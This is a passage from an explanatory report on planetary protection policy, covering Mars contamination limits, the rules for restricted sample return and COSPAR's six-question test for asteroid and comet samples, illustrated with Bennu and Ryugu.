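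Conley and her predecessor at NASA, John Rummel, replied in the same journal with *Four Fallacies and an Oversight* (Rummel and Conley, 2017). They objected that their opponents had not shown that proper cleaning was unaffordable. They also criticized the idea that scientists could identify any contamination afterwards by comparing genetic sequences. That method assumes that Martian life uses nucleic acids that can be sequenced, and it would be especially risky with material from a region that Earth organisms had already contaminated. They saw no reason to prefer contamination by robots now to contamination by people later, and added that future crews might depend on the water and other resources that a dirty robot had spoiled.

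Fairén and colleagues are right that the arrival of astronauts sets a deadline. COSPAR accepts that astronauts on the surface cannot do all their work inside closed systems, and that nobody can specify in advance every microbe they will bring. The deadline is a reason to send robots soon, but it does not justify cleaning them less thoroughly. COSPAR already wants robots to examine any uncharacterised site before a crew goes there. If the first robot in a Special Region detects microbes it carried from Earth, scientists will have lost the chance to study the region uncontaminated, which Fairén and colleagues wanted to preserve.

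The remaining disagreement is largely about money, and the available figures support Rummel and Conley. ESA's April 2026 estimates, reported by בליזובסקי, are close to the low shares of mission cost mentioned earlier, at up to about 5% for landing its Rosalind Franklin rover and less than 1% for its Trace Gas Orbiter. Five percent of Curiosity's $2.5 billion cost would be $125 million. That is a lot to spend on cleaning, but it would rarely decide whether a flagship mission flies. A small company with a cheap lander might find the fixed costs of laboratories and specialist staff much harder to afford. Sterilising an entire lander could also cost more than ESA's figures suggest.

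The National Academies committee that reported in 2021 took a narrower approach than either the review board or Fairén and colleagues, looking for places where a lander could safely carry more microbes than Category IVa allows. It concluded that NASA could relax the limits for missions that stay on the surface, or that dig no deeper than a metre where there is no evidence of ice. These missions would have to keep a conservative distance from caves and other openings to the subsurface, where a microbe would be out of the sunlight. This advice keeps the strict treatment for Special Regions and addresses part of the objection about wind, since the distance is meant to allow for drifting microbes. Mission planners still have to decide how large that distance should be, which is difficult.

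*The COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy For Robotic Missions To Mars* (Cowing, 2025) reports that COSPAR's panel also reviewed the Mars rules in 2021, when smaller agencies and companies were taking more interest in the planet. The 2026 policy cites the National Academies but keeps the spore limits.

### From counting spores to calculating risk

The debate has since shifted from the size of the limits to whether teams should have to count spores at all. COSPAR traces the IVa limits to older probability calculations, which involved a 1 in 10,000 chance of conditions suitable for growth on Mars. Mission teams now use the resulting spore limits without repeating the calculations. The update the panel endorsed in September 2026 would let a team do its own. According to Cowing, the team would model how contamination could spread from its spacecraft and show that the chance of a contamination event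 is at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The existing limits would remain as an alternative.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works. A lander leaves Earth with 300,000 spores. If 1% survive the journey, 3,000 are left, and if 1% of those come off the spacecraft, 30 reach the ground. If one in a thousand of those survives the radiation, and one in a thousand of the survivors reaches a place where it can grow, the expected number of spores that start growing is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, and the mission passes. If one in a hundred survivors reaches such a place instead, the expected number is 3 in 10,000, and the same lander fails.

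Under this method, a team can therefore benefit from choosing a safe site, which it cannot do under a flat spore limit. But the result also depends on quantities that are much harder to measure than spores on a metal plate. A team that wants to avoid expensive cleaning has an incentive to choose optimistic values for them, so someone else needs to set the acceptable ranges.

NASA has given part of that job to a temporary expert group called M-FORCE. In its call for members, NASA asked the group to reassess the ranges for the release, survival and growth of microbes on Mars, using more than 60 years of data on the planet's atmosphere and surface, and to examine whether the cleaning practices inherited from Viking work. The group's work covers Category III orbiters and Category IVa landers, but not the Special Regions that Fairén and colleagues wanted to explore. NASA planned the work for September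 to November 2026.

The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, ordered an immediate return to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission without waiting for the results. Cowing published the directive on 29 September. In it, Isaacman argued that the agency's policies belonged to a different era and that the 50 years originally set aside for biological exploration were nearly over. COSPAR, however, counts 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so every new mission starts a new period.

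Isaacman kept the existing requirements for missions that are actively searching for life. COSPAR places missions that enter a Special Region for some other purpose in Category IVc, and he did not explain how NASA would treat those. He also wrote that NASA aims to "further reduce this threshold". Read literally, a lower probability would be a stricter limit, which fits poorly with his wish to explore faster. NASA's planetary protection officer has until December 2026 to recommend how to put the changes into effect, and is to consult COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines". NASA could move ahead of the international policy, as it did on the Moon in 2020.

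M-FORCE had not reported by 26 October 2026. Cowing (2026), in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*, writes that the team had met at the NASA Safety Center in Cleveland and expected to give Isaacman its findings within weeks. Its eight outside members included planetary scientists and a professor of law. NASA intends to publish the findings after approving them.

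## Samples from Mars: what restricted Earth return requires

COSPAR uses six questions to determine whether a sample return from a small body or icy world is restricted, but it classifies all returns from Mars as restricted. A Mars team therefore cannot avoid the restriction by choosing a dry site or a shallow sample. Scientists have not reached a consensus that Mars is lifeless.

In 1997 the National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, advised NASA to treat Martian samples as hazardous until proven otherwise. It reviewed that advice in 2009 in *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*. By then biologists had found microbes on Earth that withstand extreme radiation, freezing cold and high salinity, and others deep underground that live on inorganic sources of energy. The council concluded that these findings made life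 in a Martian sample more plausible. It still judged the potential for large-scale harm to be low, though "not demonstrably zero", and chose to keep the strict advice as a precaution.

### Collecting a clean sample

The requirements start before launch. Unless it has a specific exemption, a lander that collects Martian samples for return has to meet the Category IVb limits, so that microbes carried from Earth do not come back with the samples and get mistaken for Martian life.

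The Mars samples are expected to contain so little organic carbon that even slight contamination could matter. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting pieces of rock in and around Jezero Crater, each weighing about 10 to 25 grams. In *Mars sample return campaign*, McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026) expect them to contain no more than about 40 parts per million of organic carbon, or at most 0.6 milligrams in a 15-gram sample. Lubricant vapour from the rover, microbes left on the hardware, or air in the laboratory where a tube is opened could add to that amount.

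No team can remove every trace of contamination from Earth, so scientists also record what remains. They place witness plates, which are clean surfaces that pick up the same contamination as the equipment around them. They can also make a genetic inventory of the microbes on the sampling hardware before launch. If a listed microbe later appears in a sample, they have good reason to suspect it came from Earth. An unlisted microbe is harder to interpret, because it could be Martian or an Earth microbe missing from the inventory.

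### Breaking the chain of contact

COSPAR requires a returning mission to "break the chain of contact" with Mars. No Martian material may reach the Earth or the Moon unless the team has sterilised it or sealed it in. The rule covers dust that sticks to a spacecraft by accident as well as the rocks that scientists chose. It also covers hardware that never went near the surface but has touched an unsterilised Martian particle.

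Suppose a small rocket carries a container of sample tubes from Mars to an orbiter. Even if the tubes are sealed, the outside of the container has dust on it. When the orbiter catches the container, some of that dust can move to the orbiter, and from there to the capsule that will enter Earth's atmosphere. The mission team has to enclose the container in something clean and deal with any dust left outside.

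*Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection*, which reports the conclusions of a working group on sterilisation, describes NASA as investigating both how to contain the samples and how to sterilise loose particles. NASA designed a Capture, Containment and Return System to fly on the orbiter. Its engineers also studied an ultraviolet steriliser that would treat the particles in space, according to NASA's *Planetary Protection Mars Sample Return and Curation Activities Publication Update* (2026).

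*Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) reports that microbes on the outside of a spacecraft, and on dust particles, can become inactive within a few Martian days in low orbit. That would reduce the risk from exposed dust. But ultraviolet light does not reach dust trapped under a bracket or in a joint, so a team would still need to show that no such dust could end up on the returning capsule.

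### When a sample must stay in space

COSPAR's policy uses its strongest wording for the landing, calling for an "absolute prohibition of destructive impact upon return". The capsule may hit the ground, but it must not break open. NASA's Genesis capsule broke open in September 2004, when its parachutes failed and it crashed in the Utah desert. It was carrying solar wind particles, so the damage was only scientific.

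No engineer can guarantee that a capsule will survive. The policy sets several acceptable probabilities of failure for the outbound journey but none for the return, so each agency has to decide how close its design must come to guaranteeing survival. NASA's 2026 list of publications includes reliability analyses for restricted missions and a planned paper on the risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris, either of which could puncture a container on the return journey.

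According to COSPAR, a team should abandon its sample in two situations. The first is when the containment of a restricted mission seems to have failed and the team cannot sterilise the sample. The second is when new evidence about the sampled body makes an unrestricted mission restricted after the team has built a spacecraft without the necessary containment, and nobody can assure a safe return. In either case, a spacecraft that has already collected the sample should not return to the Earth or the Moon.

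Holding the sample at a space station until someone finds a solution would not satisfy the policy either, because the environment it protects includes artificial objects orbiting the Earth or the Moon.

COSPAR's abandonment clause applies when containment "is thought to be compromised", so doubt about the seal is enough to trigger it. But a team can only act on a doubt if it has some way of noticing a problem. In 1997 the National Research Council wanted teams to verify and monitor the seal through every phase of the mission. The 2009 committee called this overly prescriptive, since finding a way to verify containment had been an obstacle in earlier mission studies, and suggested that the money might be better spent on extra seals. Extra seals make a leak less likely, but choosing them over verification leaves the team less able to tell whether one has happened, which weakens the abandonment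 clause as a second line of defence.

Once a capsule is falling towards the Earth, nobody can call it back. A team that wants to be able to obey the clause therefore has to keep its spacecraft on a path that misses the Earth for as long as possible, and check everything it can before the final course correction. The policy is also voluntary, and following it could require the government responsible for the mission to throw away a sample that had cost billions of dollars, possibly because of an ambiguous sensor reading.

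### A laboratory that seals in both directions

After landing, the sealed container would go to a laboratory usually called a sample receiving facility. The National Research Council recommended keeping the container closed until it arrives there. SpaceNews compared the facility the council had in mind to the secure laboratories where the US Army and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study Ebola. Those laboratories operate at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest of the four levels.

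Mars samples have to be contained and also protected from Earth microbes. An Ebola laboratory, like the Apollo trailer, keeps its air pressure low so that the virus stays inside. A cleanroom for delicate samples uses higher pressure, so that a leak pushes air out and keeps dirt away. Low pressure alone would not protect Mars samples, because air drawn in through a torn glove would carry Earth microbes towards a rock that scientists are testing for life, and could create the false positive that the outbound cleaning was meant to prevent. Designers therefore have to nest one kind of enclosure inside the other.

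In 2009 the council found that no existing facility combined all the required features. It thought a combined facility was feasible, "albeit challenging", because some laboratories had long experience of containing pathogens and others of keeping extraterrestrial material clean. It noted that new BSL-4 laboratories could typically start work at lower biosafety levels two years after completion, but needed several more years to become fully operational at level 4. The council therefore wanted the Mars facility to be fully operational at least two years before any samples arrived.

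Planners have tried to keep the sample-receiving facility small. Carrier and colleagues, reporting for a group that planned the science for the NASA and ESA campaign, recommended that it house only work that could not reasonably be done elsewhere: the safety tests, the first description of the samples, and measurements that cannot wait or that sterilisation would ruin. Other work would go to outside laboratories, which have instruments too large or specialised for the facility. The National Research Council suggested putting samples that have not yet passed the safety tests in secondary containers, so that outside scientists could examine them without opening the containers.

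This arrangement depends on samples eventually leaving the facility. If the tests cannot clear them, outside scientists can work only on sterilised pieces, and the facility would need more instruments to study the rest. Planning was still at an early stage at the time of a NASA presentation on curation. The presentation lists an ESA study of the design, cost and schedule of a purpose-built facility, and a US environmental analysis that was to cover the facility and the transport of samples from the Utah Test and Training Range.

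### What would count as safe

Before any part of the sample leaves containment, COSPAR requires the team either to carry out a programme of life detection and biohazard testing or to use a proven method of sterilisation. COSPAR calls this "an absolute precondition" for distributing the sample.

In a note under this rule, COSPAR writes that universal biohazard tests and proven sterilisation "might not be credible" before scientists have evaluated the samples for evidence of past or present life. Apollo's biologists relied on tests of this kind, but a healthy mouse shows only that lunar material did not sicken it during the test. That is little evidence against a slow-growing organism that affects plankton. Sterilisation is also hard to prove, because laboratories test a method by killing organisms they can grow and count, and nobody has a Martian organism. COSPAR expects more realistic tests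 to become possible after scientists have found a life form and studied it.

In 2022 a COSPAR working group published the Sample Safety Assessment Framework. The group had set out to judge whether Martian samples could harm the Earth's environment, but concluded that such effects are practically impossible to predict, even when a known species from Earth enters a new ecosystem. It therefore narrowed the question to whether scientists can rule out Martian life in the samples. Under the framework, scientists start by assuming that life is present and assess whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. If it is not, the samples stay in containment for what the group called a Hold and Critical Review.

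The framework uses Bayesian statistics, a method of updating a probability as evidence comes in, to decide how much of a sample to test. In an invented example, the team starts by assuming a 10% chance that a tube contains Martian life. Any life would be patchy, so even if the tube contains some, each piece tested has a 30% chance of revealing it. After ten pieces show nothing, the chance of life in the tube is about 3 in 1,000. After twenty, it is about 9 in 100,000, which is low enough to pass a release limit of 1 in 10,000.

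If life is patchier and each piece has only a 10% chance of revealing it, the chance of life after twenty clean pieces is still about 1 in 75, and the team would need 67 clean pieces to meet the same limit. At a tenth of a gram each, those pieces would weigh 6.7 grams, almost half of a 15-gram sample. This is why the National Research Council worried about uneven samples and wanted non-destructive methods wherever possible. The calculation also depends on the starting probability, the chance of detection and the release limit. Experiments on similar rocks from Earth can improve the chance of detection. The release limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the framework did not set one.

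### From a framework to a protocol

McDonnell and colleagues describe a three-step protocol that a team assembled by NASA and ESA developed from these ideas between September 2023 and August 2024. Scientists first measure how much the material varies within and between tubes to decide how many pieces to test. They then compare the organic molecules in those pieces with an "abiotic baseline", the mixture that chemistry produces without life. Life on Earth builds its large molecules from a fairly small set of parts, so it leaves an unusually concentrated pattern. The method does not require Martian life to use DNA, but it does assume that such life is carbon-based.

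Biological tests follow only if the second step finds signs of life. Scientists would then try to determine whether the signal is ancient or recent, and whether it comes from Mars or Earth. Old organic matter is recognisable because its long chains have fallen apart and its molecules have lost the reactive groups that living cells use. If doubt remains, the team recommends reading the sequence of any chains directly. It rejects the common technique of copying DNA first to get enough to read, because copying can multiply contamination from Earth and works only if Martian life uses the same genetic letters. Scientists may have to treat a sequence that matches nothing in the databases as hazardous until they show otherwise.

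Evidence of ancient life alone would not keep a sample in containment, because fossils cannot reproduce. This seems reasonable if scientists judge the condition of the molecules and not just the age of the rock. The National Research Council had raised the possibility that organisms could stay alive for very long periods inside some geological deposits.

COSPAR's policy keeps a sample contained if scientists detect a "non-terrestrial replicating entity", but McDonnell and colleagues could not identify a definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry is alive and able to reproduce. Most microbes on Earth do not grow in laboratories, and a Martian one would probably be even harder to grow. Their protocol therefore treats signs of recent Martian biology as a potential hazard without waiting for proof that anything can replicate, which is stricter than the policy's wording and much easier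 to apply.

What happens after a positive result is less clear. The team recommends keeping the sample in biological containment and convening experts to decide what to do next. That leaves a hard decision to people who have not yet been appointed, at a time when many laboratories would want part of the sample. The National Research Council had asked for detailed release criteria to be set before the samples came back, and for international partners to take part in the reviews. In January 2026 the detailed protocol was still a draft awaiting comments from specialists, according to NASA.

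Sterilising all the samples would be simpler, but it would badly damage the evidence that makes them worth the expense. Organic molecules are sensitive to sterilisation, as are many of the minerals that form in habitable conditions, so scientists might be unable to tell what a sterilised sample had contained. Sterilised samples might still suit scientists who only want to date a rock.

### The meteorite objection

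Large impacts throw rocks off Mars, and some eventually land on Earth, where nobody quarantines them. The National Academies' 1997 report estimated very roughly that 5 of the approximately 500 meteorites falling on Earth each year might come from Mars. Fairén and colleagues, who argued for sending less thoroughly cleaned robots to Special Regions, wrote in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* that if Martian microbes exist, they have been arriving for billions of years. Containing a few hundred grams of rock at great expense would then protect the Earth from something that has already reached it many times.

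The National Research Council replied that nobody knows whether a microbe could survive the trip from Mars in a meteorite. The impact could heat the rock enough to kill anything inside, and so could radiation over a long journey through space. Scientists also cannot tell from present evidence whether earlier arrivals caused harm, such as an extinction or an epidemic hundreds of millions of years ago. The council judged that the same organisms would be more dangerous in a returned sample than in a meteorite, and concluded that the meteorites do not justify relaxing containment.

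The reply is persuasive because a sample return mission removes the hazards that might sterilise a meteorite. Engineers design the container to keep the rock as it was on Mars. The journey takes months or a few years, whereas many meteorites drift through space for millions of years. Scientists also choose rocks from places where life might once have existed, while an impact throws out whatever it hits. The meteorites are therefore reassuring about organisms that could survive ejection and long exposure to radiation, but they are little guide to organisms that could survive only in a sealed tube.

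Such a delicate organism would probably do badly on a warm, wet planet full of competitors, which is a good reason to think the risk is small. National Academies' *The Potential for Large-Scale Effects*, a chapter of the council's 1997 report, judged the chance of a living organism in a sample to be low, and the chance of disease or environmental damage to be even lower. But even a small risk to the whole biosphere can justify an expensive building, particularly when the first samples could help settle the question.

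Even Fairén and colleagues wanted to keep the rules for returning material to Earth. *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (Whetsel, Levine and colleagues, 2025) also supports keeping them. It endorses "assured containment" until scientists better understand the possibility of unidentified microorganisms in future samples, which leaves room for lighter rules later.

COSPAR accepts a version of the meteorite argument for small bodies and icy worlds. For these, one of the six questions is whether equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, and a confident yes is enough to lift the restriction. Mars missions cannot use this exemption. If they could, their teams would have to show that a battered meteorite is "equivalent" to a carefully preserved core from an old lakebed, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that.

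### China first, then perhaps NASA

China's Tianwen-3 mission will probably be the first test of these rules. It is due to launch around 2028 on two Long March 5 rockets and bring back about 500 grams of material around 2031 (David, 2026, *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*). The mission consists of a lander, an ascent vehicle, a service capsule, an orbiter and a re-entry module. The samples have to pass from one vehicle to another, and dust could travel with them at each transfer.

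Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (August 2026) reported plans for a laboratory in Hefei, in the first phase of a "Deep-Space Science City". Staff there will sterilise, unseal and process samples and assess the biological risk. The Deep Space Exploration Laboratory, which will run part of the facility, says it will protect both the samples and the Earth's biosphere. Li Hang, who heads its development planning department, said China would follow COSPAR's policy, an assurance COSPAR's panel had already received.

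The schedule looks tight. To meet the National Research Council's advice, the Hefei laboratory would have to be fully operational by around 2029, about three years after Xinhua described it as still to be built. China may be able to build and commission it faster than the laboratories the council had in mind. Xinhua gave neither a completion date nor a containment level, which outsiders will need to judge whether the laboratory is ready.

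NASA has collected rock samples on Mars but has no mission to bring them to Earth. The Perseverance rover has left some in sealed tubes on the ground and carries others. One estimate for returning them reached about $11 billion, with arrival in 2040, which NASA judged too expensive and too slow. Another review gave 2035 as a possible arrival date, at a cost of about $8 billion. Congress ended funding for the existing programme in January 2026.

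On 9 November 2026, Tiffany Morgan, director of NASA's Mars Exploration Program, announced a study called the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture. Starting in January 2027, its strategy team will review the mission's requirements, earlier lessons and purchasing options, and it will report in the winter of 2027–2028. By then Tianwen-3 should be close to launch or already on its way. China may therefore have to decide in practice what counts as adequate containment and a convincing test before NASA has chosen a design.

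### Returning crews

These requirements are harder to meet with astronauts, because a crew on the surface cannot do all its work inside closed systems. Some Martian dust will therefore get into the habitat, and probably into the astronauts. COSPAR still makes protecting Earth from back contamination the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration, and says its goals should not be looser for crewed missions.

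The policy asks for a quarantine capability and procedures, during and after the mission, in case the crew may have come into contact with a Martian life form. One crew member should have primary responsibility for the planetary protection measures that affect the crew. The team should keep monitoring the microbes that travel with the astronauts, because a doctor who finds an unfamiliar bacterium on the way home will need to know whether it was there at launch. Pristine samples from Special Regions or uncharacterised sites remain under restricted Earth return even if an astronaut collected them by hand.

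COSPAR does not specify how long the quarantine should last. Apollo's 21-day quarantine was based on how diseases behave on Earth, and planners for Mars have no better guide until they have studied Martian material. This is one argument for sending robots to collect samples first. At the November meeting where Morgan spoke, the planetary scientist Bruce Jakosky argued that returning samples before people go would help identify hazardous chemicals and dust, let scientists look for living organisms before humans arrive, and give agencies practice in planetary protection.

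The abandonment clause is the hardest part of the policy to apply to people. COSPAR defines a sample as any material from another body aboard a returning spacecraft, including material that stuck to it by accident. Under a literal reading, a crewed ship with dust from Mars in its cabin is carrying an uncontained sample, and nobody can sterilise the crew. Apollo's planners decided in advance that saving an astronaut's life came before quarantine. The 2026 policy calls for a comprehensive protocol for returning both samples and crew on crewed missions, but does not specify whether the crew's lives or quarantine should come first if a ship from Mars cannot be made safe.

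## Asteroids and comets: the six-question test

The six questions used to decide whether a sample from an asteroid or comet is restricted come from the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Biological Potential in Samples Returned from Planetary Satellites* (1998). NASA requested the study because several sample missions were in preparation, including Stardust, which was to collect comet dust, and MUSES-C, a Japanese asteroid mission later renamed Hayabusa.

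The council's task group had no direct evidence of life on any small body, so it reasoned from what organisms on Earth need and what kills them. It ruled out partial containment, leaving two options for a returned sample: the strict containment already recommended for Mars, or no containment beyond what scientists need to keep the sample clean.

### The questions and the reasons for them

Each question is about what "the preponderance of scientific evidence" indicates. By this the task group meant evidence strong enough to support an informed judgement by researchers in the field, and it attached no number to the phrase. The National Research Council gave a reason for each question. In plain words, they are:

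1. Was the body always without liquid water? The chemistry of life has to take place in solution, and the task group knew of no other plausible solvent on a small body.
2. Was it always without energy that an organism could use? Life cannot start or continue without a source of energy. On small bodies this would more likely be chemical reactions in rock than sunlight.
3. Did it always have too little organic matter to support life? Organisms need carbon compounds as building blocks. Carbon dioxide and carbonates also count if the body had something like hydrogen to react with them, because some microbes on Earth live that way.
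4. Did it heat up beyond 160°C after its liquid water disappeared? The bonds that hold proteins and DNA together do not last at such temperatures. The order matters because life could have started in water that was still there after an earlier hot period.
5. Has it received enough radiation to sterilise organisms from Earth? The task group assumed that the large molecules of extraterrestrial life would be about as sensitive to radiation as ours.
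6. Does equivalent material already reach the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites? If so, the Earth has already been exposed to whatever the material contains.

The 160°C limit is theoretical. At the time, the highest temperature at which biologists had seen microbes grow was 113°C. The task group could not exclude growth above 160°C under high pressure, but it expected sample missions to visit low-pressure environments.

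Radiation in space kills organisms slowly. Some bacteria of the genus *Deinococcus* survive a dose of 2 million rads, more than 100 times what kills most organisms. Background radiation in space delivers 10 to 30 rads a year, so reaching that dose would take roughly 67,000 to 200,000 years. The task group estimated that radiation would inactivate organisms on a body's surface within 50,000 to 1 million years, and organisms a metre or more down within 10 million years. Dormant organisms can withstand other hazards, but they cannot repair accumulating radiation damage. Most asteroids are more than 4 billion years old, so the main doubt is about material that was shielded by burial until recently.

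### One yes is enough

COSPAR requires containment only if the answer to all six questions is "no" or "uncertain", so a single "yes" makes the return unrestricted. This is sensible for most of the questions, because life needs water, energy and organic matter together, and enough heat or radiation would kill it even if conditions had once been favourable.

Because a single "yes" is enough to release a sample, adding a question can make the test more lenient but never stricter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists have a 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and that their errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong "yes" would be about 26% with six questions and 30% with seven. Real errors are not independent, since the same meteorites inform several of the answers, but an extra question would still raise the chance. Most safety checklists become stricter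 as people add items, but to tighten this one COSPAR would have to remove a question or demand better evidence for a "yes".

The council's original rule called for containment if all six answers were "no", and did not mention "uncertain". Read literally, it could have exempted a sample from containment because scientists did not know an answer. The task group instead recommended strict containment for P- and D-type asteroids, two dark types common in the outer asteroid belt, because scientists knew so little about their composition and had not matched either type to any meteorite. COSPAR's wording makes that caution explicit. Under it, convincingly matching a meteorite to a D-type asteroid could be enough to lift the restriction.

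The test is less able to rule out life that came from somewhere else. The task group noted that some dormant organisms can survive almost completely dried out, with no food or energy. A body that never had liquid water could therefore carry a microbe that arrived on a rock from another world. A "yes" to the question on water, energy or organic matter shows only that life could not have started or grown there, which gives little assurance about a moon like Phobos that orbits close to Mars.

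The meteorite question also conflicts with the purpose of unrestricted return, which is meant for bodies without life of their own. A "yes" doesn't depend on whether the asteroid has life, so it would release a sample even if the asteroid were full of microbes. A panel that suspected life would probably recommend containment anyway. COSPAR tells teams to use the best multidisciplinary advice, and the task group described its approach as a guide, not "an inflexible protocol".

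### Bennu, question by question

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft sampled Bennu, a dark, carbon-rich asteroid. Before the mission, a team could have answered the test's six questions using what the National Research Council had written about carbon-rich asteroids in general.

The answer on water is "no", because the meteorites that best match these asteroids, called carbonaceous chondrites, contain minerals that liquid water altered early in the solar system's history. Ice inside the asteroids melted soon after they formed, perhaps because of heat from short-lived radioactive elements, and theoretical estimates suggest the water lasted up to 100 million years. The answers on energy and organic matter are also "no". The task group concluded that some of these asteroids, and possibly most, had briefly met the conditions for the origin of life, and it found no grounds to rule out that life emerged.

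The answer to the heating question is "no" or "uncertain". The liquid water disappeared more than 4 billion years ago, and the task group knew of no way for an asteroid to stay warm after that. However, some carbonaceous asteroids show no sign of water-bearing minerals on their surfaces, which may mean that moderate heat dried them out.

Radiation is harder to judge, and a cautious team would answer "uncertain". Cosmic rays should have sterilised the surface, but collisions turn asteroids over, and much of their interior may never have been within reach of cosmic rays. Natural radioactivity in the rock would probably have killed dormant organisms in the interior too, although pockets of ice could have protected them.

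The remaining question is whether similar material reaches Earth naturally. Carbonaceous chondrites fall on Earth as meteorites, and the task group thought it likely, though not rigorously proved, that they come from carbonaceous asteroids. The answer is therefore "yes", which makes the return unrestricted. Natural influx decides the result for this type of asteroid, even though the task group put it last in a list of criteria roughly ordered by importance.

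The argument from meteorites is stronger here than it was for Mars. The National Research Council described a natural influx ranging from a continuous fall of fine dust to rare impacts by bodies tens of kilometres across. Objects a few metres to tens of metres wide arrive quite often, and can fairly gently deliver material that cosmic rays never reached. An asteroid's gravity is also so weak that fragments can escape without the violent launch a rock needs to leave Mars.

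The word "equivalent" is the weak point. The task group thought that the vast majority of carbonaceous chondrites came from fewer than ten parent asteroids, mostly in parts of the belt from which gravity can steer fragments towards the Earth. The reflected light of these dark asteroids has few distinctive features, so astronomers can match them to meteorites only loosely. Before a mission returns, its team can have some confidence that meteorites come from the type of asteroid it is visiting, but cannot tell whether any came from that particular asteroid.

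Comets pass the test for a different reason, which is that they have probably never held liquid water. The National Research Council concluded that comet nuclei had very likely never melted, although this was "not firmly proven". Calculations showed that radioactive aluminium could have melted a solid nucleus as small as 20 km in radius, but in a porous nucleus water vapour would have carried the heat away through the gaps. The best estimates of comet density, about a third that of water, suggested that they were porous. Comets that had passed the Sun many times also had much the same chemistry as new arrivals, which would be surprising if they had once melted throughout. The material that reaches the Earth naturally is weaker evidence. Comets supply a significant share of the dust, but scientists had not identified any meteorite as a likely piece of a comet. In 2023 the National Academies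 repeated the finding that life on comets is extremely unlikely, and judged it consistent with NASA's and COSPAR's current guidelines.

### Four missions without containment

Four of the unrestricted returns that Likavčan counted were missions to comets and asteroids. The last column of this table applies the 1998 reasoning to each type of body, but the agencies may have given more weight to other answers.

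| Mission | Body | Return | Answer most likely to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stardust | Comet Wild 2 | Unrestricted | Never had liquid water |
| Hayabusa | Itokawa, a stony asteroid | Unrestricted | Similar meteorites reach the Earth |
| Hayabusa2 | Ryugu, a carbonaceous asteroid | Unrestricted | Similar meteorites reach the Earth |
| OSIRIS-REx | Bennu, a carbonaceous asteroid | Unrestricted | Similar meteorites reach the Earth |

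Likavčan also places all four in Category II for the outbound journey. That category fits Itokawa poorly, because COSPAR now lists heat-altered asteroids of its kind in Category I. The difference does not affect the return.

The task group did not intend to clear these bodies permanently. It was highly confident that samples from the Moon and from the outer ten metres of comets arriving for the first time needed no containment. It was less sure about most other comets and about carbonaceous and stony asteroids, and wanted an advisory committee that included experts from outside NASA to review the latest evidence before each mission.

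The water question covers a body's whole history, so a carbonaceous asteroid that is dry today still gets a "no" if it was once wet. Specialists sometimes summarise the case more loosely. In *Volatile Sample Return in the Solar System*, Milam, Dworkin and colleagues (2020) expected small bodies to qualify for unrestricted return because of their history of radiation and lack of liquid water. That reasoning works for comets, but not for asteroids that once had liquid water.

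### What the Bennu samples changed

OSIRIS-REx brought back 122 grams of dust and pebbles, according to UNB's *Are we all aliens?*. Scientists announced on 29 January 2025 that the samples contained organic building blocks of life and salts left by ancient salty water, according to FOX 29's *NASA's returned asteroid samples reveal building blocks for life* (2025). Tim McCoy of the Smithsonian Institution, one of the lead authors, said such an environment could have been essential to the steps that lead from chemical elements to life.

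These findings make Bennu look more hospitable than it did before launch. The "no" answers on water and organic matter no longer depend on meteorites that only probably came from similar asteroids. The survival of delicate organic compounds makes it less likely that Bennu ever became very hot after the water disappeared. The salts show that minerals were once dissolved in water, which does not support the idea that Bennu never had usable chemical energy.

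None of this changes the outcome, because the answer to the question about meteorites is still "yes". *Challenges and opportunities in using amino acids to decode carbonaceous chondrite* (2025) reports the amino acids in 42 carbonaceous chondrite samples, including material from Bennu and Ryugu. Researchers therefore treat the returned samples as belonging to the same family as the meteorites. This supports the "yes", but it does not prove that everything in Bennu has a counterpart in meteorite collections.

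A returned sample can still count as equivalent to a meteorite that lacks its salts, because the test concerns what reaches the Earth. Salts dissolve, so a meteorite that has lain in damp ground may have lost minerals that a sealed capsule preserves, but they would still have been in the meteorite when it landed.

The 1998 report noted that carbonaceous meteorites contain simple molecules thought to be important for the origin of life, but found no evidence that the chemistry had gone further toward life.

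The decision to leave Bennu's samples uncontained therefore looks right, since the Earth has received far more of this kind of material than any spacecraft will bring. The same reasoning would not extend to a future mission that drilled for ice deep inside a carbonaceous asteroid, because ice could have protected dormant organisms from radiation and is much less likely than rock to reach the ground intact. The comparison holds only if the material that arrives naturally is equivalent to the sample, so the depth of collection can matter as much as the choice of asteroid.

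### Microbes on a grain from Ryugu

One of the returned asteroid samples had microbes on it. In 2024 Matthew Genge of Imperial College London and his colleagues reported rods and filaments on a grain from Ryugu, with sizes and shapes that matched those of microorganisms. The number of filaments grew and then declined, at a rate that suggested the population doubled about every five days. The researchers concluded that microbes from Earth had colonised the grain after its return, despite precautions against contamination.

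The changing numbers were strong evidence of contamination. A population that doubles within days would not have sat on an asteroid for millions of years and then started to grow in a laboratory. The researchers would have found it much harder to tell where the filaments came from if they had looked only once or if the microbes had already died. Carbonaceous meteorites had already caused what the 1998 report called "numerous false alarms" about ancient organisms.

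The discovery of the filaments had no regulatory consequences because Ryugu had unrestricted status. Under restricted return, the filaments could have become the kind of false positive that COSPAR warns about. COSPAR's glossary defines "false positive" broadly enough to include contamination that scientists later recognise as such.

Cleaning a spacecraft before launch reduces one source of false positives, but the episode also shows that a microbe can still get onto a grain years later, when someone cuts or mounts it for a microscope. Sterilising the tools does not fully solve the problem, because dead microbes leave organic molecules behind. Milam and colleagues count even sterilised microbes as a serious obstacle to analysis. Laboratories that receive unrestricted samples have good scientific reasons to keep them clean, even though planetary protection does not require it.

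### Torifune: a decision made in flight

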